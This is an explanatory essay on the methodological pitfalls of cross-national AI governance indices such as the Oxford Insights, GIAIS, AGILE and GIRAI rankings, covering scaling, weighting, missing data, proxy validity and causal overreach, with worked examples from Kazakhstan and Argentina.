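# Methodological pitfalls in cross-national statistics used to argue AI governance claims

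## How country rankings and correlations enter arguments about AI policy

Cross-national statistics compare countries on a common measure, such as income per person or life expectancy. Over the past decade, several organisations have begun to publish such statistics about artificial intelligence. People now regularly cite them in arguments about AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions, strategies and standards by which societies steer how people build and use AI. Most of these arguments rely on either a ranking, which orders countries by score, or a correlation, which describes how closely two measures move together across countries. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), who compile the Government AI Readiness Index for the British consultancy Oxford Insights, list UNESCO and the G20 among the bodies that use it as a benchmark.

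### From raw facts to a rank

A composite index combines many indicators into a single score for each country. An indicator is one measured item, such as whether a country has an AI strategy. Compilers usually group indicators into pillars and average each group before they compute the final score. The Oxford Insights index (the Oxford index) has 69 indicators in six pillars. Kazakhstan, which ranks 58th of 195 countries in the 2025 edition, can serve as an example of how the score is calculated.

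Raw facts come in different units. A strategy exists or it does not, a supercomputer has a speed, and some percentage of the population is online. Compilers therefore convert every indicator to a common scale, usually 0 to 100. One widespread method is min-max scaling:

scaled score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If internet use ranged from 10% in the least connected country to 98% in the most connected, a country at 76% would score 75. Pillar scores are averages of these scaled scores. Iida and colleagues give Kazakhstan 88.00 for Policy Capacity, 53.88 for AI Infrastructure, 64.63 for Governance, 73.59 for Public Sector Adoption, 39.85 for Development and Diffusion, and 37.38 for Resilience, which covers how a government handles the social and security risks of AI.

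The last step is an average in which each pillar has a weight, its share of the final score. Working backwards from the published figures gives weights of 10, 25, 15, 15, 25 and 10%, in the order above:

0.10 × 88.00 + 0.25 × 53.88 + 0.15 × 64.63 + 0.15 × 73.59 + 0.25 × 39.85 + 0.10 × 37.38 = 56.70

That is Kazakhstan's published total, and the same weights also give the totals for India (66.55) and Türkiye (58.91), but not for Australia. Australia's pillar scores come to 75.73, while the regional chapter on the Pacific lists 73.11. The lower figure cannot be right for a country in 9th place, because Norway, in 10th, has a total of 74.84. The 73.11 is probably left over from the version that Oxford Insights published in December 2025 and replaced a month later because its scores were wrong.

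Ranking countries by their total scores discards the distances between them. With these weights, Romania (57th) has 56.73, Kazakhstan (58th) 56.70, Bulgaria (59th) 56.60 and Peru (60th) 56.51, so four places fall within a quarter of a point. Argentina, in 56th, is a point and a half ahead of Romania.

### The main indices

The indices differ in subject. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) divides them into those about developing and adopting AI and those about governance and responsibility. The Oxford index, the IMF's AI Preparedness Index and Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool fall in the first group. The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) falls in the second, and the Global AI Index, from the British news company Tortoise Media, counts as both. Despite its name, the AGILE Index (AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index) also covers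 both subjects, because one of its four pillars scores how advanced a country's AI research, infrastructure and industry are.

| Index | Publisher | Countries | Stated subject | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford index | Oxford Insights | 195 | How far a government can harness AI to benefit the public | 2025, corrected January 2026 |
| GIRAI | Global Center on AI Governance | 135 | Responsible AI governance, from a human-rights standpoint | Second, 2026 |
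| AGILE Index | Center for Long-term AI and partner institutes in Beijing | 40 | Whether AI governance keeps pace with AI development | July 2025 |
| Global Index for AI Safety (GIAIS) | Two of the institutes behind AGILE | 40 | Governance of AI safety | February 2025 |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) | 36 (2024 edition) | Strength of national AI ecosystems | November 2025 |
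| Global AI Index | Tortoise Media, now The Observer | 93 | National AI capacity | 2025 |
| AI Preparedness Index | International Monetary Fund | 174 | Preparedness for adopting AI | 2024 |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) | 80 | Fit between AI policy and democratic values | Fifth, April 2025 |

The dates matter because these publishers release their indices on different schedules. GIRAI has a 2026 edition, while the Oxford Insights website still listed the 2025 index as its newest in late October 2026. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), CAIDP has published every year since 2021. The OECD (2026) also launched an index in February to track how far governments carry out its own AI recommendation.

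Different indices can have the same name, and an index can change what it measures without changing its name. WITSA's *The Global AI Index 2026, a Diagnostic of the AI Ecosystem Development* comes from an industry federation and covers 128 economies. It shares only its name with the index that Taiwan News describes, in which The Observer scores 93 countries on 108 indicators. Until 2024 the Oxford index measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services; the 2025 edition addresses the broader question in the table. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, cite the 2025 edition but describe it by the old question.

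A country's rank within a single index can depend on a setting. The 2024 version of Stanford's tool combined 42 indicators in eight categories, weighted by a panel of experts, and ranked the United States first, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) notes that small countries such as Singapore move to the front when indicators are counted per person. Both rankings are valid, because total output is the natural measure of a country's weight in the world, while output per person is closer to measuring how intensively a society works on AI.

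### What a correlation coefficient measures

A ranking uses one score per country. A correlation needs two, for example an AI governance score and national income per person. The usual summary is Pearson's correlation coefficient, written r. For countries with values x and y, where x̄ and ȳ are the averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

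The top of the fraction grows when countries that are above average on one measure are also above average on the other. The bottom rescales it so that r always lies between −1 and 1. If r is 1, all the countries lie on a rising straight line, and if r is −1, they all lie on a falling one. If r is 0, there is no straight-line relationship, although there may be a curved one.

Suppose five invented countries have incomes per person of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand dollars and governance scores of 40, 55, 45, 60 and 50. Their average income is 30 thousand dollars and their average score is 50. The products of the deviations add up to 250, and the squared deviations add up to 1,000 for income and 250 for the scores, so r = 250 / √(1,000 × 250) = 0.5. The square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight line fitted to the other accounts for. Here r² is 0.25, so income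 accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores. An r of 0.5 can be misread as meaning that income accounts for half, which is one reason r² is safer to quote.

The correlation coefficient r has no units, so it doesn't show how many points of score go with an extra thousand dollars (a quarter of a point in the example). It is also symmetric, so swapping income and score leaves it at 0.5. A reader therefore can't tell from r alone which of the two measures influences the other, or whether either does.

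### Four kinds of claim

In February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris, Saudi Arabia ranked 11th of 40 countries in GIAIS. Economy Middle East reported this under the headline *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety*. The index's six pillars are governance environment, national institutions, governance instruments, research status, international participation and "existential safety preemption", meaning preparation for AI risks to humanity's survival. Saudi Arabia credited its rank to its share of published AI safety research, its governance framework and its part in the AI safety summits. These are largely things that governments and researchers produce, and a high rank is some evidence of official attention to AI safety. It does not show that people in Saudi Arabia face less danger from AI systems than people elsewhere, although "11th in AI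 safety" could be read that way.

A government can also choose which ranking to announce. Taiwan News reports that Saudi Arabia is 14th overall in the Observer's index, while the headline in the country's own Saudi Gazette, *Saudi Arabia ranks 5th globally, first in Arab world* (2025), referred to growth of the AI sector in the Global AI Index.

On 24 December 2025, Kazakhstan's ministry for AI announced that the country had climbed from 76th to 60th in the Oxford index. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Central Asia in Government AI Readiness, Ranks 60th Globally* called this one of the strongest improvements anywhere. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* interpreted the rise as a sign of better policies, digital infrastructure and adoption of AI in public administration.

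*Kazakhstan advances in Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (Usmanova, 2025) reported in December that the country scored 50.15 for infrastructure and 55.87 overall. A correction in January raised infrastructure to 53.88, lowered Resilience from 39.76 to 37.38 and brought the total to 56.70. The two-place rise that followed came from the correction, not from any event in Kazakhstan. A ministry report described in Eurasianet's *Government report highlights artificial intelligence gains in Kazakhstan* (2026) gives the corrected rank of 58th alongside the old "16-spot" improvement, though a rise from 76th to 58th is 18 places. A more serious problem for the trend is that the 76th place comes from an edition with a different research question. Some of the climb may be real, since Kazakhstan passed an AI law and started up a supercomputer in 2025, but comparing ranks from editions with different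 research questions does not show how much of the change comes from the country's progress and how much from the compilers' revisions.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) report a "generally positive correlation" between total score and GDP per capita across the 40 countries in their *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*. They read it as a sign that economic development often supports stronger AI governance, but add that some poorer countries score well and some richer ones do not.

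The index's averages by income group show why richer countries have higher total scores. High-income countries average 48 on AI development against 24 for middle-income countries, and 58 against 38 on governance instruments such as strategies and laws. Middle-income countries are slightly ahead on governance environment (72 to 71) and governance effectiveness (46 to 43). About half of rich countries' advantage therefore comes from the AI development pillar, which scores their AI industry and research rather than how they govern AI. The correlation between income and total score is sound as a description, but it is considerably weaker evidence about governance alone than the index's name suggests.

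The most familiar causal claim in AI policy is that strict rules slow innovation. The US executive order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in AI" rests on this premise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarizes the order as rescinding earlier AI directives to promote innovation and remove regulatory barriers. The order's case does not depend on country data, but a defender could compare the $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 with the smaller sums in places with stricter rules, and conclude that the rules account for the gap. National wealth, among other things, could produce the same pattern.

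Writers can easily move from correlation to cause without noticing. *Oxford’s Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released*, a commentary by the civil-society digital policy project CADE, notes that readiness correlates with policy coherence, then within a few lines states that some well-resourced countries "underperform due to policy fragmentation". The index contains scores for one year and has no test that could support this causal claim.

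The same shift in US policy also lowered the United States from first to second, behind China, in the AGILE governance ranking. Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the country's more lenient line on AI legislation, including the repeal of the 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. The US government regards removing such rules as progress, so whether the lower rank reflects worse governance depends on what the reader wants AI policy to achieve.

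### The chain behind a claim

All these claims pass through a sequence of steps. The argument that strict AI rules slow innovation, and that a parliament should therefore reject a pending AI bill, uses every one of them:

1. **Concept.** Someone decides what "strict" and "innovation" are to mean.
2. **Indicator.** Measurable items stand in for those ideas, perhaps the number of binding AI laws and the amount of private AI investment.
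3. **Score.** Scaling, weights and averages turn the items into one number per country.
4. **Comparison.** The numbers go into a ranking, a comparison over time or a correlation.
5. **Cause.** The pattern becomes a statement that one thing produces the other.
6. **Conclusion.** The general statement becomes advice about this bill in this country.

A correlation claim stops at the fourth step when it is worded as carefully as Zeng and colleagues first word it. Ranking and trend claims also stop there on paper, but people who announce a rank usually expect the listener to infer that good policy caused it and that more of that policy is needed. An error at an early step carries through to the later ones, usually unnoticed. Kazakhstan's 16-place figure was affected by two errors, a wrong score at the third step and a new research question at the first, and the only sign of them in the ministry's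 figures was a subtraction that no longer came out right.

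## Whether the indicators measure what the argument needs

A subtraction revealed the error in Kazakhstan's figures. A mismatch between an indicator and the idea it stands for is harder to find, because the numbers can all be correct. A bathroom scale, for example, can show the right weight and still be a poor measure of health. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its makers say it measures.

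Most indicators in AI governance indices are proxies. Nobody can directly measure how well a government controls the risks of AI, so compilers count the laws, institutions and research papers that they expect to go with good control. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argued in 2023 that the concept of "AI readiness" is so ambiguous that its proxies differ from one index to the next.

Two tests identify most bad proxies. The coverage test checks whether an indicator covers the whole concept and nothing else. A count of AI laws is an incomplete measure of "strict regulation" because it leaves out enforcement, and it is also too broad if it includes general cybercrime laws. The separation test checks whether countries that differ on the concept get different scores. An indicator fails this test if every country scores 100, or if it gives a funded programme and a press release the same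 score.

Whether an indicator passes the coverage test depends on the claim it is used to support. The number of AI safety papers from a country is a fair measure of how much its researchers work on safety, but a poor measure of how safe its residents are.

### What GIAIS counts

GIAIS is a good case for these tests because headlines such as the Saudi one present it as a measure of safety itself. The subtitle of Zeng, Lu and colleagues' *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) describes its subject more modestly, as "AI Safety Readiness". The index scores each country on 12 dimensions. The table omits the two on existential safety, where no government earned any credit.

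| Dimension | What the compilers count | Source | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity status | General cybersecurity commitments | Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency | Good arrangements for protecting networks |
| AI safety incidents | Recorded incidents, with fewer scoring higher | OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Few recorded incidents |
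| National institutions | AI safety institutes, networks, labs and consortiums | Survey of public information | The government has a body that the compilers accept |
| Laws and regulations | National laws "relating to" AI safety | Survey of public information | A law or bill exists |
| Technical and policy frameworks | Guides and testing tools | Survey of public information | A guide or tool exists |
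| Publications | Papers that match safety keywords | DBLP, a computer science bibliography | Researchers publish on safety topics |
| Patents | Patents that match "AI Safety" or "AI Security" | World Intellectual Property Organization | Inventors file patents with these words |
| Government, industry, and academic and civil society engagement (three dimensions) | Presence in ten international meetings, statements and commitments | Records of the ten activities | People or officials from the country took part |

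Only the incident dimension concerns harm, and counts of recorded incidents have their own problems. The other nine dimensions measure activity or general conditions.

The laws dimension has the weakest coverage, with entries for fourteen countries. Most entries are general laws on cybersecurity or online content, such as China's Cybersecurity Law, Saudi Arabia's Anti-Cyber Crime Law and the UK's Online Safety Act. Six appear to be bills, judging by their titles or numbers, including Canada's C-26 and a US Senate bill from the 2015–16 Congress. Some of these bills later became law, but the list does not separate bills from laws. Zeng, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that laws aimed specifically at AI safety are scarce. In AGILE, however, largely the same team normally does not count general cyber laws as AI legislation. The text of the *Global Index for AI Safety* also lists New Zealand among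 nine countries with both a law and a framework, but its appendix shows no law for New Zealand and shows both for Singapore.

The frameworks are more relevant to AI governance. The UK gets credit for Inspect, a software tool for testing AI models, and the United States for its AI Risk Management Framework. But these entries show only that a tool or framework exists, not how many developers use it.

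China (9,521 papers) and the United States (9,319) together produced more than half of the 40 countries' safety papers. The index also reports each country's safety papers as a share of all its AI papers. Singapore has the highest share at 9.1%, followed by Saudi Arabia at 8.3%. Saudi Arabia's share comes from 217 papers. Developers anywhere can use a published paper's findings, so any protection it brings can extend beyond the country that produced it.

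On international participation, one researcher's signature can be a country's only credit. Ten countries, including Sweden, Poland and Russia, have a single tick out of ten, for the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 2023 open letter that individuals signed.

A high total would mean that people are safer only if regulators enforced the laws, developers used the guides and applied the research, and governments kept to what they signed. GIAIS has no data on any of these conditions.

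### Argentina's AI safety institution

Argentina ranks 13th of 40 in GIAIS with 27.9 points, just ahead of Italy (27.7) and India (27.5) and well behind the Netherlands in 12th place (40.2). It has no entry for a law or a framework and took part in none of the ten international activities. Unlike Italy and India, it is one of nine countries with an entry for a national AI safety institution. The other eight entries are bodies that study or test AI systems, such as the UK's AI Safety Institute, while Argentina's is the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security (UIAAS, from its Spanish initials). The compilers present it as one of the diverse ways countries are building institutions for AI safety research.

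The Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 710/2024* (2024), which the security minister signed on 26 July 2024, founded the unit as a police unit that uses AI to prevent, detect, investigate and prosecute crime. Its eleven functions include patrolling social media and the dark web, using facial recognition to find wanted people in live camera footage, predicting future crimes from past crime data, profiling suspects, patrolling by drone and monitoring social media for signs of unrest. The ministry's director of cybercrime heads the unit, and the federal police and security forces supply its members. None of the eleven functions is about testing AI systems, studying how they fail or protecting people from them.

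Press and academic accounts are consistent with the resolution. *Argentina goes Minority Report with new AI security unit*, in the Buenos Aires Herald, reported the ministry's promise to "predict future crimes and help prevent them". The official in charge told La Nación (2024) that the aim was to improve procedures the police already used. *Argentina* (2025), in the University of Oxford's AI Justice Atlas, lists the unit under law enforcement.

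The mistake may come partly from the Spanish word *seguridad*, which means both "safety" and "security". The unit's full name refers to AI *applied to* security, so the unit uses AI for security work rather than working on AI safety. But the compilers' source for the unit is a government notice about new tools against cybercrime, which should have made the unit's purpose clear.

One could defend the entry by reading "safety" to include public safety, but the same reading would then have to apply to police forces elsewhere. The resolution names the United States, China, the UK, Israel, France, Singapore and India as pioneers in using AI in government and security forces. GIAIS lists no police unit for any of them, and no institution of any kind for Israel or India.

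The entry's effect on Argentina's score depends on the weights. If GIAIS weights its six pillars equally, as AGILE does its four, and the unit earned the full 100 points for its pillar, it contributed 16.7 of Argentina's 27.9 points. Without it, Argentina would have 11.2 and rank last, below Peru (15.8). If the unit earned only 50 points, removing it would still drop Argentina to about 34th.

Later evidence makes the entry look worse. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) found that the unit has broad functions and no specific external oversight, and that the security ministry spent at least $1.2 million on surveillance technology in 2024 and 2025, including a licence for the facial recognition service Clearview AI. Amnesty is a campaigning organisation, and the ministry did not necessarily buy the technology for the unit. In August 2026, the OECD's *AI-Powered Mass Surveillance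 in Argentina Raises Human Rights Concerns* (2026) added Amnesty's findings to the incident monitor that GIAIS uses for its incident data. A new edition of GIAIS could therefore credit Argentina for the unit under institutions and deduct points under incidents for the kind of surveillance the unit was set up to do.

### Points for having a document

AGILE's AI strategy dimension is the average of four yes/no indicators, each worth 100 points for yes and 0 for no. They cover whether a country has published a national strategy and whether that strategy has an implementation plan, mentions training and has an ethical component.

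All 40 countries have a strategy, as Zeng and colleagues report. The indicator therefore adds 25 points to every country's score on the dimension and has no effect on the order. In general, if a share p of countries scores 100 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, is

$$100\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

If countries score 100 for having a strategy and 0 for not having one, the standard deviation of the scores is 50 when half the countries have one, about 16 when 39 of 40 do, and 0 when all 40 do. The indicator did separate countries in the previous edition, when South Africa had no strategy.

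Very different strategies can earn the same score. Switzerland updates its strategy every year, while Indonesia's covers 25 years, and both earn 100. The implementation indicator is better because it requires verifiable targets or specific, actionable plans, but a government can meet that requirement without ever funding the plan.

AGILE gives a country 100 points for a general AI law in force, 50 for one in preparation and 0 for neither. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it gave South Korea, whose parliament had passed an AI law that was not yet in force, the same 50 points as a country with only a published draft.

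### Public trust as a sign of effective governance

AGILE's fourth pillar, "AI Governance Effectiveness", has five dimensions. One is social acceptance, which draws mainly on a survey by the polling company Ipsos. Respondents said, for example, whether they trust AI not to discriminate against any group and whether AI products excite them. Higher agreement gives a higher score.

Trust can rise because regulators do their job, but also because people have little experience of AI failures or the press does not report them. If a hiring system discriminates, a public that trusts it is worse informed, but the index still counts that trust in the country's favour. In the survey results, trust is high in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Mexico, and lower in Sweden, Canada and France. Zeng and colleagues find that it tends to fall as income per person rises, which is part of the reason why middle-income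 countries score slightly higher than rich ones on "effectiveness".

The survey also covered only 32 countries, so figures for at least eight of the 40 must come from elsewhere. When an indicator has no data for a country, the compilers estimate the missing value from the country's scores on related indicators.

The rest of the pillar has a similar problem. It includes school mathematics results, Google searches about AI, the gender balance of AI researchers and contributions to open-source software. None of these measures whether a regulator has investigated a company or whether companies comply with a rule. With equal weights at each level, social acceptance makes up a fifth of the pillar and 5% of the total, so a 20-point gap in acceptance moves a country's total by one point. The effect is larger when somebody quotes the effectiveness pillar by itself, because the same gap moves the pillar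 score by four points.

### Governance research found by keyword

Zeng and colleagues measured research on AI governance by searching the DBLP bibliography for AI papers with certain words in their titles, such as "transparency", "privacy" and "for human". By this method, governance papers rose from 10.4% of AI publications in 2020 to 14.4% in 2025.

A title search includes papers on other subjects. For example, a paper on "privacy-preserving" machine learning usually presents a technique for training models without pooling the data and does not discuss law or oversight. The search also misses governance papers whose titles lack the search terms, and because DBLP covers computer science, it misses much of the work by lawyers and political scientists.

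Suppose a country produces 1,000 AI papers, of which 60 are about governance. The keywords find 40 of these 60, along with 80 technical papers. The index then counts 120 governance papers, two-thirds of them wrongly, and gives a share of 12% when the true share is 6%. These numbers are invented, and the compilers' description of the method gives no error rate. Hand-checking a few hundred titles per country would provide one. Without that check, a country with many specialists in privacy techniques can look like a centre of governance research.

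### General data in place of AI data

GIRAI's "enabling conditions" pillar consists of 15 indicators from outside databases, including the World Bank's measure of the rule of law, the Global Peace Index and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources. Adeleke and colleagues include them because general conditions can support or hold back responsible AI governance.

That reasoning is fair for the rule of law. A country with weak courts will probably enforce its AI law badly, so the rule of law is a plausible proxy for enforcement, which the index cannot measure. The link is weaker for peace and weaker still for electricity. Data centres use a lot of power, but the low-carbon figure covers a country's entire power supply, and a country with plentiful hydropower can score well without any AI policy.

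In GIRAI, low-carbon electricity counts as much as policy on AI safety and security, with each making up 3% of a country's score before penalties. The five dimensions have equal weight, and within each, enabling conditions make up 30% and AI policy 60%. Low-carbon electricity is one of two enabling conditions in the ethics and sustainability dimension (0.5 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 3%). AI safety and security policy is one of four AI policy indicators in the trust and safety dimension (0.25 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 3%).

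Adeleke and colleagues also recalculated the ranking with one indicator removed at a time. Removing low-carbon electricity changed it most, by a total of 34 places across 135 countries, or an average of a quarter of a place per country. The indicator fits the concept poorly, but on this evidence it rarely affects a country's rank. General data also tie the score to national wealth, since rich countries tend to have stronger courts and better public services.

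### Policy made to raise a score

An indicator can be valid when its compilers choose it but become invalid later because governments respond to it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes this tendency of measures to stop working once people treat them as targets.

Suppose 10 of 40 countries have published an AI strategy, and 8 of the 10 have funded it. A published strategy is then a good sign of funding. An index starts giving points for publishing a strategy, and 20 more governments publish one, but only 2 of them fund it. Now 10 of 30 published strategies are funded, so the share with funding has fallen from 80% to 33%, even though the index still counts strategies in the same way.

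Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, argues that governments have begun to "invest for the index". His strongest case is Saudi Arabia, whose 2024 strategy for data and AI aimed to rank the country among the top 15 in AI and the top 10 in an open data index. This shows a government aiming at a rank, but not which policies changed as a result or whether they were worse than the alternatives.

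His other cases are weaker. He presents climbing innovation rankings as only one of the reasons the United Arab Emirates created AI ministries and recruited foreign talent. He also suggests that good scores from the IMF and AGILE indices reinforced the European Union's ambition to regulate AI. Both indices first appeared in 2024, after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so they can't have started that policy. He argues that the Global AI Index reinforced a US policy of favouring venture capital, but American venture capital is much older than any AI index.

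In a footnote, he adds that several Latin American governments published strategies, often in English, to gain visibility in indices such as Oxford's, even where the budgets were negligible. This matches the example above, though he calls the evidence anecdotal. He also reports that Brazil and Chile invested in ethics and rights-based frameworks that bring little recognition in the rankings, so not every government follows the incentive. Chatham House wrote that climbing the rankings had become a matter of policy for many states. The incentive is real and could plausibly shape policy, but there is little evidence that it has done so on a large scale. A better test would compare the budgets behind strategies that governments published before and after an index began to reward them.

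Indicators differ in how easily a government can raise them. A ministry can write a strategy in months, but improving the courts takes many years. The general data in GIRAI cover AI governance poorly, but they are much harder to manipulate than a yes/no score for a document.

### What the compilers reply

The main defence of document-based indicators is that researchers can find a law, archive it and let a reviewer in another country check the score, whereas they mostly cannot observe enforcement. Inspections, warnings and internal decisions often stay confidential, and countries that publish them do so in different forms. Adeleke and colleagues therefore accept only publicly available, verifiable evidence, and they state that GIRAI does not assess whether governance measures work or how AI systems affect people.

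Counting documents is also useful because a score of zero for laws shows that regulators have no law to enforce. A high score is less informative, because enforcement may be strong or absent.

The 2026 edition of GIRAI goes further than the first edition in scoring implementation. For each of 17 policy indicators, such as human oversight or safety and security, a country can earn up to 22 points, which the compilers convert to a scale of 0 to 100. Up to 16 points are for the legal or policy framework, and most of those depend on its type, with 12 for a binding law, 7 for a guideline and 1 for a draft. One of the 16 is for arrangements to carry it out, such as a responsible body and monitoring. The other 6 points are for government initiatives, at 2 points each for up to three, whereas the first edition counted only one government action.

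Two hypothetical countries can earn the same score under the new method. One passes a binding law that applies to all sectors, covers every required theme and went through public consultation, but the country names no responsible body and starts no programmes. It earns 12 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 15 points. The other issues a guideline with the same scope and themes and runs three programmes to put it into practice. It earns 7 + 1 + 1 + 6 = 15 points. The second country's programmes raise its score, but it still ties with a country that has done nothing beyond passing a law. The method also gives every initiative the same weight, so a small pilot project earns as many points as a national inspectorate.

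The 2026 edition also deducts points for documented government use of AI in seven categories of "unacceptable risk", including biometric surveillance, social scoring and misuse in law enforcement. One case lowers a country's total by 4%, two by 7%, three by 9%, and four or more by 10%, so a country with 60 points falls to 54 after four cases. The penalty applies to 35 of the 135 countries. It also moves scores in the right direction for a case like Argentina's, since police use of facial recognition on live camera footage could lower a country's GIRAI score, whereas GIAIS gave credit for a unit with that function.

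The penalty depends on someone discovering the system and publishing the evidence. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder where civil society is weak or the state restricts information. A government can hide five such systems without penalty, while one whose journalists expose a single system loses 4% of its score.

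## How weights and averaging decide a ranking

Even with good indicators, a ranking depends on how its compilers combine them. They must put the indicators on one scale, fill in missing values, give each part a weight and average the results, and each step allows several defensible methods. Statisticians from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre write in the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) that building an index "owes more to the craftsmanship of the modeller" than to universal scientific rules.

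### Putting indicators on one scale

Min-max scaling, which gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100, depends entirely on those two countries. The main alternative is the z-score, which expresses a country's distance from the average in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sigma}$$

A country's z-score is z = (x − x̄)/σ, where x is the country's value, x̄ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. The AGILE Index converts z-scores to a 0–100 scale with the formula 50 + 25z, setting results below 0 to 0 and results above 100 to 100. A country at the average scores 50, a country one standard deviation above it scores 75, and every country two or more standard deviations above it scores 100.

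Suppose five countries have private AI investment of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 billion dollars. The last column of the table scales their ranks instead of their values.

| Investment ($ billion) | Min-max | AGILE formula | Ranks, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 36.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 37.2 | 25 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 37.8 | 50 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 38.5 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With min-max or z-scores, one very large investor pushes the other four scores close together, so the indicator barely separates them. With ranks, going from 1 to 4 billion earns three times as many points as going from 4 to 100 billion. Neither result is wrong, since a reader who cares about world power in AI will want the large gap to show, while someone comparing small economies will want to see the small gaps.

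AI data are often skewed because the United States and China are so far ahead. For such indicators, Zeng and colleagues standardise in several rounds and set some of the scores aside each time, which keeps differences among the smaller countries visible. Where size matters, they also average a country's score for its total with its score per person or per unit of GDP, so a country with 5 for the total and 3 for the ratio gets 4. This gives size and intensity equal weight, although a table of weights would not show it.

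Min-max scaling can also exaggerate small differences. If literacy ranged only from 97% to 99%, the lowest country would still get 0 and the highest 100. In GIRAI, Adeleke and colleagues scale each policy indicator from 0 to the 22 points a country could theoretically earn, but they scale general conditions, such as the rule of law, from the lowest to the highest value they observed. The lowest country on each general condition therefore gets 0 and the highest gets 100, while a country needs all 22 points to get 100 on a policy indicator.

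### Filling in missing values

The compilers of the AI indices fill in missing data in different ways before averaging. For AGILE, Zeng and colleagues multiply the previous year's figure by the average growth across all countries. If there is no earlier figure, they use the country's own score at the next level up, which has the same effect as leaving the indicator out for that country. For example, if a country scores 80, 60 and 40 on three indicators and has no data on a fourth, the missing score becomes 60, the average of the three, and the average of all four is still 60.

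Adeleke and colleagues instead use the average of countries in the same region and income group. If those countries average 20, the same country gets 50 overall. Stanford's index uses the median, or middle value, of all countries, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*. With a median of 45, the country gets 56.3. If the missing value were actually 10, the correct average would be 47.5, so the three methods would be off by 2.5 to 12.5 points. In the Oxford index, a quarter of a point can span four places.

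AGILE's rule assumes that a country performs about as well on the missing item as on the rest. That assumption fails for public trust in AI, which tends to fall as income rises, while digital inclusion, another dimension of the same pillar, tends to rise. If no survey covers a poorer country, the rule could make that country's public look less trusting than it is.

Adeleke and colleagues object to leaving gaps empty for a similar reason, because doing so in effect gives the country its own average on other topics. Their data cover an average of 96.4% of the 15 general indicators, but the gaps are concentrated in certain countries. Palestine lacks 8 of the 15, Kosovo 7, and Antigua and Barbuda 5. When the auditors replaced the estimates with zeros, Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each moved by ten or more places. Adeleke and colleagues accept that these two countries' ranks may reflect the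 estimation method more than actual policy.

Countries with weak institutions may publish less data, so missing data can be a sign of poor performance. The OECD warns that no statistical test can show whether values are missing for this reason. It quotes the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Donald Rubin, who wrote that filling gaps in the data can lull people into "the pleasurable state of believing that the data are complete after all".

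### Three countries, three orders

Most AI indices use a weighted arithmetic average. With pillar scores x₁ to x_k and weights w₁ to w_k that add up to 1,

$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

A geometric average multiplies the scores instead, with the weights as exponents:

$$\text{score} = x_1^{w_1} \times x_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times x_k^{w_k}$$

This example uses three invented countries, each scored on pillars for rules, enforcement and general conditions. The unequal weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 are those GIRAI gives its pillars for AI policy, civil society engagement and enabling conditions.

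| Country | Rules | Enforcement | Conditions | Weights 0.6/0.1/0.3 | Equal weights | Equal weights, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 70 | 76 | 56.7 | 39.8 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 65 | 70 | 45.5 | 55 | 51.5 |

With the unequal weights, the order is A, B, C. With equal weights, it is A, C, B. A geometric average with equal weights gives C, B, A, the reverse of the first order. The data for each country are the same in all three rankings.

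With an arithmetic average, a high score on one pillar can make up for a low score on another. When rules have a weight of 0.6 and enforcement 0.1, one point on rules counts as much as six on enforcement, so country A ranks first with strict laws that it barely enforces. The geometric average penalises uneven profiles, and the score is 0 if any pillar with a positive weight is 0.

Adding makes sense if the score measures how much governance work a country has done, but multiplying is more accurate if it measures how well the country's rules protect people, because a law that nobody enforces protects few people, however strict it is. The averaging method also interacts with the weights. A geometric average with the 0.6/0.1/0.3 weights gives A 67.0, B 50 and C 41.8, which restores the original order.

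In 2010 the United Nations switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean for its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, so that a good result in one dimension would no longer fully offset a bad one in another.

### Where the weights come from

For the first edition of GIRAI, members of the core team each distributed 100 points across the pillars. Government frameworks and actions together received 80%, and non-state actors received 20%. The 2026 edition adapts these weights to a new structure and gives civil society 10%. Adeleke and colleagues justify that weight by arguing that civil society influences policy indirectly and that its data are harder to compare.

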